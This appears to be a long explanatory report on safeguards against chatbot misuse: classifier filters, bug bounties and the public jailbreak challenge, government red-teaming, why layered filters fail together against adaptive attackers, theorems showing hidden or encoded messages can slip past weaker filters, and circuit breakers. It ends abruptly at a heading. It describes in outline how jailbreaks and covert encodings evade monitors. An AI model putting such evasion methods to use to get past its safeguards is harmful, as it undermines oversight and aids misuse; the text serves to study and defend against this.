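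Some systems only flag conversations for later review, so they can tolerate more mistakes than systems that block answers. Since June 2026, Claude has written a short safety assessment, hidden from the user, after many of its answers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, these assessments on Claude Fable 5 identified 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, with a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 10 million conversations would produce about 100,000 false alarms, far too many for a system that blocked answers. The 78% figure measures only agreement with the other classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

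### Why the strongest filters cover so few subjects

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on weapons of mass destruction partly because a beginner using a chatbot to make one would need detailed, correct answers to many separate questions and couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. A filter that blocks or spoils some of the answers may therefore ruin the whole project.

The paper illustrates this with a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. With an unguarded chatbot, the attacker has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the filters, the attacker gets a full answer for 60% of the steps and a partial answer, which gives only a 50% chance of success, for the other 40%. The average chance per step is then

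0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77

If filters lower the chance of success at each step from 95% to 77%, the chance of completing a 50-step project falls from about 8% (0.95^50) to about 0.0002% (0.77^50). This calculation is crude, because real steps depend on one another and an attacker can ask again after a failure. But it helps explain why filters are less useful against simpler crimes. For a two-step crime, the same filters reduce the chance of success from 90% to 59%.

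False alarms are another reason for a narrow scope. Each new subject adds more of them, and if 20 filters each blocked a different 0.05% of traffic, together they would block 1%. Every filter also needs its own rules and expert testing. A company may accept some blocked chemistry questions to prevent a mass poisoning, but it would find as many false alarms hard to justify to prevent shoplifting.

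Rules are also easier to write for some subjects than for others. An international treaty lists the chemicals that matter most for chemical weapons, and few people outside specialist work need help producing them. Drugs are a much more common subject, and patients, nurses, parents, novelists and people who use drugs all have legitimate questions about them. Much of what a trafficker would ask also looks ordinary.

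Under the 2025 rules for chemical weapons, the filter should treat content about other crimes, such as bomb-making, phishing, fake identity documents and hacking, as harmless. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with these, but it listed them as harmless so that the filter would learn to recognise chemical weapons and leave the rest to other safeguards. Even if such a filter worked perfectly, it would let through a question about hiding drugs in a lorry. It would also let through the bombing scenario in GAO's tests, unless that involved a chemical weapon. Anthropic wrote these rules for an experiment, so the ones for its current products may be broader.

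Anthropic and OpenAI have since extended strong protections to cyberattacks. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic uses the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as for Opus 5. It treats Sonnet 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which the system card for Fable 5 defines as relating to the synthesis of existing weapons rather than new ones. That card also describes classifiers for cybersecurity. According to NeuralTrust, which sells security products for AI, Opus 5 has a probe that checks all traffic for cyber misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a trained language model. The filter lets users look for weaknesses in source code, which programmers do to protect their own software, but blocks the same work on compiled programs, where the user is more likely to be an attacker. Approved security professionals can ask Anthropic to lift some of the blocks.

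The strictness of a filter also depends on what the model could do without it. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports that the filters on Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than those on Fable 5, and connects this with Opus 5's more limited abilities in dangerous areas. An attacker gains less from a weaker model, so its developer can accept a filter that misses more harmful requests.

OpenAI combines filters with limits on who may use a model's most dangerous abilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company does not give everyone equal access to GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, lists "trust-based access" alongside biological and chemical safeguards. Checking who the user is can reduce false alarms that a better classifier can't, because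 a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question in the same words.

For drug crime, the main protection is still the model's own refusal, sometimes with a general moderation filter around it. Llama Guard, one such filter, had a category in its original policy for helping people illegally produce, transfer or consume controlled substances, with 566 labelled prompts. But this one small filter also had to learn to detect violence, sexual content, weapons, self-harm and every other kind of criminal planning. By contrast, Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons had large sets of synthetic examples on a single subject, and testers spent thousands of hours looking for ways around them.

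## Do external filters hold against attackers who adapt?

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. Participants could see when the filters blocked them and try something else, so these tests resemble real adaptive attacks more closely than any static test does. Readers often treat the results as if they came from a single version, although the first version tested was never practical to use.

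### The prototype

Sharma and colleagues ran the first test through HackerOne, which organises bug bounties, programmes in which firms pay outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, ranging from professors and experienced red-teamers to newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Over two months they put in an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The researchers calibrated this estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which may have been too high.

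Participants knew the system's design, which Anthropic had described to them, but could attack it only by sending it messages. They were asked to find one jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if, under an automated marking scheme, it had at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

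None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant answered six by that standard across several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all.

The best reports mostly exploited the marking scheme, with softened questions or very long answers that picked up points. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, so the figures probably overstate how much the participants extracted. But because participants could earn money this way, they had less reason to look for real holes in the filters, and stricter marking might have led them to find more.

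The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected to the goal itself, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The goal reflects Sharma and colleagues' assumption that a beginner would need nearly all the answers. If one answer were enough, the result would look much worse, since four reports contained successful attacks on even the most resistant question and more than 30 contained successful attacks on the easiest.

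All of this applies to a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic. Any filter that a company could use with paying customers would have to refuse less, which would make it easier for attackers to get past.

### The public challenge of February 2025

The paper reports only automated tests of the cheaper version of the filters. Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, a game with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic does not explicitly say which version it used, but the subject and the company's description of the challenge as a test before deployment suggest it was the cheaper one.

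The 339 participants who got past the first level together spent about 3,700 hours and exchanged over 300,000 messages with the system. After two days, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question. The other two did not meet its criteria. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000. Whether a jailbreak is universal matters if other people will reuse it, but much less to the person who found it, since all four winners got detailed answers to all eight questions.

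The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so a method that worked early on still worked later. But a real attacker does not have to stop after seven days. The participants averaged only about 11 hours each, and all the complete successes came just before the challenge closed, so a longer challenge might well have produced more.

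Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions a single bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak. That jailbreak came from the public challenge, while the earlier bounty, on the much stricter prototype, produced none.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, from a rebuilt version of the first design to the one with a probe. Participants again attacked through the API, this time with eight questions. The researchers counted a serious weakness when an attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

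| System | Queries | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probe first, then probe and filter together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The people who found the four complete jailbreaks of the first design reported that each took an average of 27 hours. The jailbreak that beat the single filter took 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours.

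The ranking is less certain than the table makes it look. Suppose the final system were exactly as weak as the first design. Testers would then expect to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and if each query were an independent try, the chance of finding no more than one would be

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

So luck could account for the difference between the first row and the last. The three newer systems together had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the first design. This is firmer evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps. This comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic changed the rules between campaigns. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, paid more for universal attacks and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes should have made the attackers more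 effective, so the newer systems may be better than they appear from these figures.

The zeros in the last column can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. A paid crowd had sent that system 569,000 queries without finding one. Anthropic reports in its summary that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system. But that system received about a third as many queries in its bounty, and its second stage still relies on the same kind of text filter, so the bounty alone is weak evidence that experts would fail against it.

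Some of the successful attacks made the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks on the first design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other, so an attacker using them would get considerably worse advice. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the large gap between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues have since described such an attack.

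### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of several companies, so its results are a useful check on Anthropic's. In December 2025, the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

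However, the effort needed had increased. The institute compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological weapons. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. For the second, experts had to invent a new one, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

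This is the best public figure for how much harder jailbreaking has become, but it comes from one attack on each of two unnamed systems. If different companies made them, part of the gap may be unrelated to time. The institute found that some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. It attributes the difference mainly to how much work each company had put into its defences.

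More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. The institute analyzed results from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, and found that a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted.

Government testers get more help than an ordinary attacker. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed and access to its internal safety monitors. The work ran from May to August 2025 and covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its models and its jailbreak classifiers. With this access, a tester can find in days what might take an outsider months, so the seven hours don't show how long a criminal would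 need.

The testers found one universal jailbreak of Claude that standard detection tools missed. CyberScoop reports that the jailbreak was so severe that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture instead of trying to patch the flaw.

The American partner, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two weaknesses in OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's engineers first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker because other safeguards would block any attack. The researchers then combined them with a known method of hijacking agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. The engineers had judged each weakness on the assumption that the other layers would hold. That mistake is relevant to any layered defence, although this attack was prompt injection, not a jailbreak.

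In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". If the technique works without an expert directing each step, the hours of expert time needed to break a system will become a poorer measure of its security, because one expert's work on the tool can serve many attacks. In May, the institute announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes tests of safeguards.

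### Filters that anyone can install

A company that can't build its own filter can install one published by researchers or AI developers. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine of these "guardrails", some in two versions, against nine attacks on the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest score on a five-point harmfulness scale. The table shows some of the results.

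| Guardrail | Average success, nine attacks | Success of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 91% |
| GuardReasoner, reading requests | 14% | 92% |
| WildGuard, reading requests | 14% | 96% |
| GradientCuff | 15% | 64% |
| Prompt Guard | 16% | 91% |
| Llama Guard, reading requests | 23% | 91% |
| SmoothLLM | 30% | 85% |

The strongest attack was a conversation in which other AI models planned each message and adjusted to the replies. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the guardrails, including those that read the model's answers as well as the user's messages. The average success rate was higher with one of the guardrails, SmoothLLM, than with no guardrail.

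Adapting didn't always get attackers past the filters. Another automated attack that adjusted to its target succeeded on 49% of requests without a guardrail, but on none with WildGuard or Prompt Guard in front of the model. This attack used single messages, so these filters seem to have had more trouble with harm that builds up over a conversation.

The better guardrails also had drawbacks. GuardReasoner, which reasons about each request before classifying it, was among the slowest and used the most memory. GradientCuff resisted the strongest attack best, but it wrongly flagged about 8% of ordinary instructions, more than any other guardrail. One version of the SelfDefend guardrail flagged 22% of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

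Wang and colleagues tested older models and did not include the commercial filters around ChatGPT or Claude, so these figures can't be compared with Anthropic's. The UK institute's tests come closest to a commercial comparison, but the institute doesn't name the systems it tested. Customers therefore have little independent evidence for choosing between vendors.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* describes a defence of several layers that the research organisation FAR.AI built from published filters such as Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard. The filters varied a great deal in quality. To the researchers' surprise, Gemma 2, an ordinary language model given a short instruction and a few examples, outperformed all the specialised filters.

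Conventional attacks on this layered defence never succeeded in scenarios of catastrophic risk, but an attack designed to get past one layer after another succeeded in 71% of those scenarios. A developer who ran only the conventional attacks would have concluded that the defence was perfect. The result comes from a research system made of open parts, so it doesn't provide a failure rate for any commercial product. It is consistent with what Nasr and colleagues found when they designed attacks for 12 published defences.

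### Why layers fail together

Companies often defend the use of several filters with a simple piece of arithmetic. If one filter misses 10% of attacks and a second also misses 10%, the two together should miss only 1%. The correct formula is

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

The second filter misses 10% of the attacks that beat the first only if the filters' errors are independent, meaning that those attacks are no more likely than others to beat the second. If it misses half of them, the pair misses 5% of all attacks. If both filters make exactly the same mistakes, the pair still misses 10%, and the second filter adds cost without catching any more attacks.

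Errors can be correlated even when neither filter influences the other, simply because some attacks are harder to detect. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and each filter misses only 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each filter misses 91% of those. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Together they miss

0.90 × 0.01² + 0.10 × 0.91² ≈ 8.3%

The second filter has barely helped, because almost everything that beats the first is hard for the second too.

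The filters do even worse against an attacker who adapts. The 8.3% is an average over a fixed mixture of attacks, but someone who has learned which attacks are hard to catch will use only those, and 83% of them (0.91²) get past both filters. This may be why FAR.AI's success rate rose from 0% to 71% against the same layers.

The survey's results for Llama Guard show the same overlap between a filter and the model's own refusals. Llama Guard let through 70.4% of the attacks on average, and without it attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time. If its errors were independent of the model's, adding it should have cut the success rate to about 16.7% (0.704 × 23.7%), but Wang and colleagues measured 22.7%. The model would have refused many of the attacks that Llama Guard blocked, and the attack that beat the model most often got past the filter every time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a similar overlap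 explains why the guardrail that let the fewest attacks through did not produce the safest system overall.

Layered filters work better when each layer uses a different kind of information. Anthropic's probe and text filter together outperformed a pair of text filters that used more compute. But Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores from another classifier, and on examples from the same source as the text filter's. If those examples lack a type of attack, both may miss it. The researchers also tested the combination on attacks that people had written before the probe existed, and an attacker who knows about both would look for messages that fool both.

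The prototype's results are more encouraging. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts, Claude with safety training alone gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. An input filter reduced that to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%, so the output filter caught about three quarters of what the input filter had missed. The gain is real, but it was measured on fixed prompts, with nobody trying to find new ones that would get past both filters.

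### How much does quick patching help?

Defenders reply to all of these results that a jailbreak that works today may not work next week. Anthropic can retrain its classifiers on newly discovered attacks. It can also watch for accounts that repeatedly set off the filters, investigate them, and update the filters if those users have found a weakness. Anthropic made this argument after the public challenge, but it had deliberately kept the filters fixed, so the challenge provides no evidence for or against the argument.

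The UK institute says the best safeguards improved partly because of greater effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Anthropic built its successor system to fix the earlier one, but this required a new design, and the two papers appeared a year apart. This and the decision to restructure the safeguards after the government tests suggest that defenders can fix a weakness in the training data much faster than a weakness in the design.

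A quick fix can also be too narrow, as OpenAI's was after Kang and colleagues reported their prompts in 2023. The case for patching depends on how long the average fix takes and how often a slight variation of the attack gets past the fix. Anthropic and the institute give neither figure in their accounts.

The vendor must also find out about a jailbreak before it can patch it. Searching for one can take many queries, and participants in Anthropic's bounties sent hundreds of thousands. A company that monitors its accounts has a good chance of noticing someone whom the filter has blocked 200 times. An attacker can reduce that risk by spreading the attempts over many accounts, or by practising on an open-weight model with a similar filter. Once they have a jailbreak that the filter doesn't detect, their requests look like those of other users.

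Patching works best against jailbreaks that spread. If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, the vendor will probably see it too, and fixing it within days would stop most of the people who might have copied it. Patching does little against an attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and asks all the important questions within hours of finding it.

The reply fails altogether for open-weight models, because people who have downloaded the old version can keep using it after the developer releases a corrected one.

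### Beaten, but at what price?

Determined experts have beaten nearly every filter they have seriously tested, so the evidence so far supports the view that filters have failed. It also supports the view that filters are succeeding, because the best ones now take so much effort to beat that most people who want to misuse a chatbot will give up.

Anthropic's tests favour the second reading for amateurs. In the public challenge, only about 1% of the people who passed the first level passed all eight, even with a grader to guide them and a cash prize to work for. Participants spent 3,700 hours in total and found one universal jailbreak, but most of those hours belonged to people who failed, so the total overstates the time a skilled attacker needs. That time is closer to the 27 to 100 hours that successful participants reported in the later bounties, or to the seven hours that the UK institute's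 experts needed.

That is between one working day and a few weeks, which is enough to stop someone acting on a passing impulse. It would hardly stop an organised group willing to spend months on a weapon and able to recruit or pay one expert. None of these tests measured deterrence directly. Their participants were researchers and bounty hunters, and people who intend a crime may be more patient or less skilled.

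The effort needed for a jailbreak also depends heavily on the subject. It has risen most for biological and chemical weapons, where companies have concentrated their strongest filters. The UK institute found it much easier to jailbreak models on other subjects, and models answered some harmful requests with no jailbreak at all. There is very little evidence that filters have made it hard to misuse models for fraud or drug trafficking. An attacker can also switch to a less protected chatbot, so one company's strong filter may only move the misuse to another company's chatbot.

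The UK institute itself doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, and somebody will eventually release one without protection. It argues instead for using strong filters on the most capable systems to delay that moment and give governments and others time to prepare, a period it calls an "adaptation buffer". It puts the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. If that estimate also holds for dangerous abilities, even an unbeatable filter would delay access to a new one by less than a year for people who can run their own models.

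## Can any filter catch everything in principle?

Testers can show that a particular filter fails, but not that every future filter will. Several researchers have therefore looked for mathematical limits that apply to every possible filter. They have found some, but each proof rests on assumptions about the filter, the model or the attacker that real systems only partly meet.

### Harm can depend on the reader

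*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats a filter as a rule that divides all possible texts into permitted and forbidden ones. If the rule concerns wording, such as a list of banned words, a program can apply it without error. But vendors mostly want rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for making a weapon. Glukhov and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce such a rule perfectly by inspecting the model's answers, because an answer may be encoded so that a reader with the key can decode it but the filter can't.

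The proof assumes that the model can put its answer into any code the user describes, that the filter has no information about which codes the user can read, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the reader can decode it. For any text the filter permits, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that text. The user might know the code, so the filter has to forbid the permitted text too. A filter that forbids even one text must therefore forbid all texts.

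A user who doesn't yet know the answer, though, needs a code that works for any message. Simple codes of this kind produce text that looks scrambled, which a filter can block. More elaborate methods hide a message in ordinary text, and according to *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), inspection provably can't detect some of them. A filter that also reads the request has a better chance, because the request may describe the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover filters that read both the request and the response, as Anthropic's newer ones do.

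### Harmless pieces can add up

The same paper describes another problem, "mosaic prompts". A malicious program may consist of functions that all have ordinary uses, and a user can ask for each one in a separate conversation. Each request then looks harmless to a filter that checks one conversation at a time. GAO's investigators may have benefited from something similar.

Even a filter that permits only two different answers can leak anything. Each answer can convey one bit, so a user could in theory collect a forbidden text bit by bit. But a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 separate conversations, and a company that monitors its accounts would probably notice.

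Larger pieces are a more realistic danger, but the user has to know which to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user learns nothing from a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet, because only someone who already knows the forbidden text can put them in the right order. An expert may need only a few missing pieces, but a beginner also needs the plan. The beginner might get the plan from the model, but a request for the whole plan gives the filter more to recognise.

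### What undecidability rules out

A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether a computer program will ever finish running, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in the 1930s. Whether a program is harmful is also undecidable. A program that carries out a calculation and then deletes the user's files does harm only if the calculation finishes. A filter that could always recognise harmful programs would therefore reveal whether any calculation finishes, which no algorithm can do.

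Rice's theorem extends this to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs. Chat models write programs, so Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to the models' answers.

The preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the general condition for a perfect filter. If a model can produce any possible text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists if and only if the vendor's policy is decidable. Under an undecidable policy, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted ones. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the limit applies to all algorithms.

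Real answers have a maximum length, however, so there are only finitely many of them, and a table could in principle list the right verdict for each. Nobody could build that table, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different answers of 1,000 tokens. But the theorem no longer rules out a perfect filter, and one much smaller than the table might exist.

Amer and colleagues also consider texts that instruct a reader to do something harmful. Their proof covers only an idealised reader who carries out every instruction exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they say it is not a theorem about persuasion. These results show that no method can recognise every harmful text in every form it might take, but they do not show that recognising a recipe for a nerve agent is undecidable. People still find antivirus software worth installing, even though Fred Cohen proved something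 similar about computer viruses in the 1980s.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

Undecidability doesn't depend on how much compute a filter uses. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the fact that companies want filters to use much less compute than the models they guard. The paper's filter can send prompts to the model and learn from the answers, but it can't inspect the model's weights.

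The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. These puzzles are quick to create, but solving one takes a set amount of computation, and using many computers at once speeds this up only slightly. If the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't, the puzzle can hide an instruction that only the model can recover. Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist but haven't proved it, so the theorem depends on that assumption.

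In outline, the theorem starts with any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, then there is also a model and a source of harmful prompts for which all of the following hold:

- The harmful prompts get harmful answers from the model.
- The model almost always responds to innocent prompts as an ordinary model would.
- No filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

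"Much faster" here means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is about the number of steps the model can spend on its work and ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If t were a trillion and ε were one half, for example, t^ε would be a million. The theorem is about rates of growth, so it can't be applied directly to particular systems, but it gives no reason to think that a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power must fail. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem when it reports that any safety system with fewer resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities.

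The theorem also shows only that some model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues construct one that looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts and obeys what it finds, and they concede that this behaviour may be contrived. They assume that the filter's builder doesn't trust the model, which makes sense for a customer who buys access to a model and can't examine it. A developer who trained the model has more reason to believe that it doesn't behave this way.

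Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. Some evidence from chatbots also supports this view. Quanta reports that a team led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by exploiting the gap between filter and model.

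A stronger version of the theorem applies to filters with more computing power than the model. It relies only on the assumptions behind ordinary encryption, but the model must hold a secret key that lets it read the attacker's hidden messages. A model with such a key has in effect been sabotaged, whereas a jailbreak works on a model whose developer was trying to make it safe.

Ball and colleagues also consider a filter that rewrites each prompt to try to destroy anything hidden in it. The filter fails if an attacker who shares a secret with the model can mark the prompt in a way that survives any permitted rewriting. Whether such marks are possible is still an open problem in research on watermarking AI text.

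### Does the same limit apply to answers?

The theorem looks even more discouraging for output filters. For any model whose answers vary enough, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that standard, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

But the proof depends heavily on its standard of harm, which can be chosen freely. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) explain that the second model hides a message in its answers, and the new standard counts any answer containing such a message as harmful. Because the filter cannot find the message, it cannot recognise the harm.

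Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with harder cases, such as a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain groups of customers. A bomb design is easier to judge, because a bomb squad commander can read it and say whether the device would work. The theorem is therefore more relevant to future systems whose advice nobody can evaluate than to most of the jailbreaks tested so far.

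### A proof of existence is not a failure rate

None of these theorems predicts how often a filter will fail. Amer and colleagues show that if the texts come from a fixed source, some filter can block every forbidden text while keeping the chance of blocking a permitted one as small as we like. They can't offer a general method for building this filter, but its existence means that undecidability alone doesn't force a high average error.

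Average error is a poor guide when some users are attackers, though, as they also point out. In simplified form, their calculation is

expected harm per use ≥ share of uses by attackers × chance that an attack succeeds × harm from a success

In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, 100 were harmful and the filter missed five. If attackers adapted until 83 of the 100 got through, the harm would be almost 17 times as great, but the filter's average error would rise by less than 0.001 percentage points.

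### What would a stronger filter cost?

The obvious reply to Ball and colleagues is to give the filter as much computing power as the model. The model has to be able to solve the attacker's puzzle, so a filter with the same resources could solve it too. Villa and colleagues suggest that a filter about as complex as the model may be unavoidable. Running one on every exchange could nearly double the cost of the service and would slow the answers.

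A cascade wouldn't solve this problem. The theorem concerns prompts that a low-compute filter can't distinguish from innocent ones, so the first stage wouldn't single them out for the higher-compute second stage.

Ball and colleagues add that somebody would have to make the powerful filter safe too, and they ask why a company that could do that would still use the untrusted model. One answer is that a filter is easier to make safe. It returns only a verdict, so an attacker who fools it still needs the other model to supply the harmful instructions.

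More computing power also does little for a filter with a bad rule. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave several filters increasing amounts of computing power. The rate of harmful answers fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter they tested, which they present as evidence of a lasting minimum level of harm. But their filters relied largely on keywords and simple patterns, and they also used keywords to judge which answers were harmful, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a capable filter could achieve.

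### Reading the model's activations

The theorem about weaker filters doesn't cover a probe, which reads the model's internal state. If the model has to decode a hidden request before obeying it, the decoded request may show up in its activations, where the probe can use it with little extra computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes the same case against outside filters, which have to run another model for each check and have no access to the internal state of the model they guard.

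Customers with only API access can't add activation probes themselves, and probes aren't guaranteed to work just because the theorem doesn't cover them. A probe learns from examples, and a hidden request might produce activations unlike any of them. Glukhov and colleagues didn't analyse such methods but doubted that anyone could guarantee their reliability. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* argues that some risks are provably undetectable by any inspection of a model's outputs, activations or reasoning.

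### Refusing what the filter cannot read

A filter can also block any input it can't interpret. Anthropic's input classifier partly does this when it blocks attempts to teach the model a code. The policy works against crude disguises, but it also blocks programmers and puzzle fans who send the model encoded text for innocent reasons.

Refusing unreadable prompts doesn't stop the ones in the theorem, because they look like ordinary prompts, and the filter would have to refuse those too. The theorem wouldn't apply if a company accepted only a short list of approved questions, since they would have too little variety to hide anything in. This might suit a bank's customer service, but Glukhov and colleagues observe that a model this restricted is little more than a large lookup table.

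Refusing too much can also be dangerous. Amer and colleagues argue that a filter may withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs, and that users can't easily judge the loss because they never see the blocked answer. They don't claim that any particular filter has done this.

### Asking several models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* proposes releasing an answer only if several models could plausibly have produced it, instead of relying on inspection. A secret message from one sabotaged model would then be unlikely to get through. The method requires running several models for each answer. It also assumes that the safe models outnumber the unsafe ones, according to *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025). That assumption is reasonable for sabotage by a single developer but less so for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on most of the models would make most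 of them unsafe at the same time.

### What a weaker filter can still do

Together, the proofs show that no company can guarantee that a filter which uses little compute and has no access to the model's internals will stop every harmful request to any model it might guard while letting ordinary users through. The proofs' cryptographic assumptions are standard, so a vendor who made this guarantee would have to explain which of the other conditions its product avoids.

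The proofs don't rule out a filter that makes misuse slow and expensive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes this view in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, which discusses a 2026 paper by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev. Vassilev builds on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. His proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts that work. He recommends that companies keep searching for these prompts, update their defences and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that finding a new weakness costs more than attackers can afford.

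Most encryption also relies on attacks taking too long, since anyone with enough time could break it by trying every possible key. Cryptographers can use the key's length to estimate how long that would take. Filter designers have no such formula, so they have to rely on how many hours skilled testers needed to get past the filter.

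## How do circuit breakers work, and do they hold?

Unlike filters, circuit breakers change the chat model itself, so that it stops producing coherent text when it starts on a harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Andy Zou was also first author of the 2023 paper on automated jailbreaks. Several of the circuit-breaker researchers, including Matt Fredrikson, worked at the security company Gray Swan AI, so they had a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the method.

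### Why act on the answer?

Safety training does little to remove a model's ability to write harmful answers, so a jailbreak only has to suppress the refusal. Zou and colleagues argue that the activations behind a harmful answer depend on the answer and not on the attack that led to it. If so, a developer could disrupt those activations using only examples of the answers the model must never give, without predicting any attacks.

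They also point out that a model writes its answer one token at a time. An attacker has to keep control through the whole answer, so every token gives the defence another chance to stop the attack.

Circuit breaking assumes that harmful answers share a fairly compact set of internal states, which training can find and disrupt. If a model can produce the same harmful text through many different activations, training may disrupt some of them and leave others intact.

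### Representation rerouting

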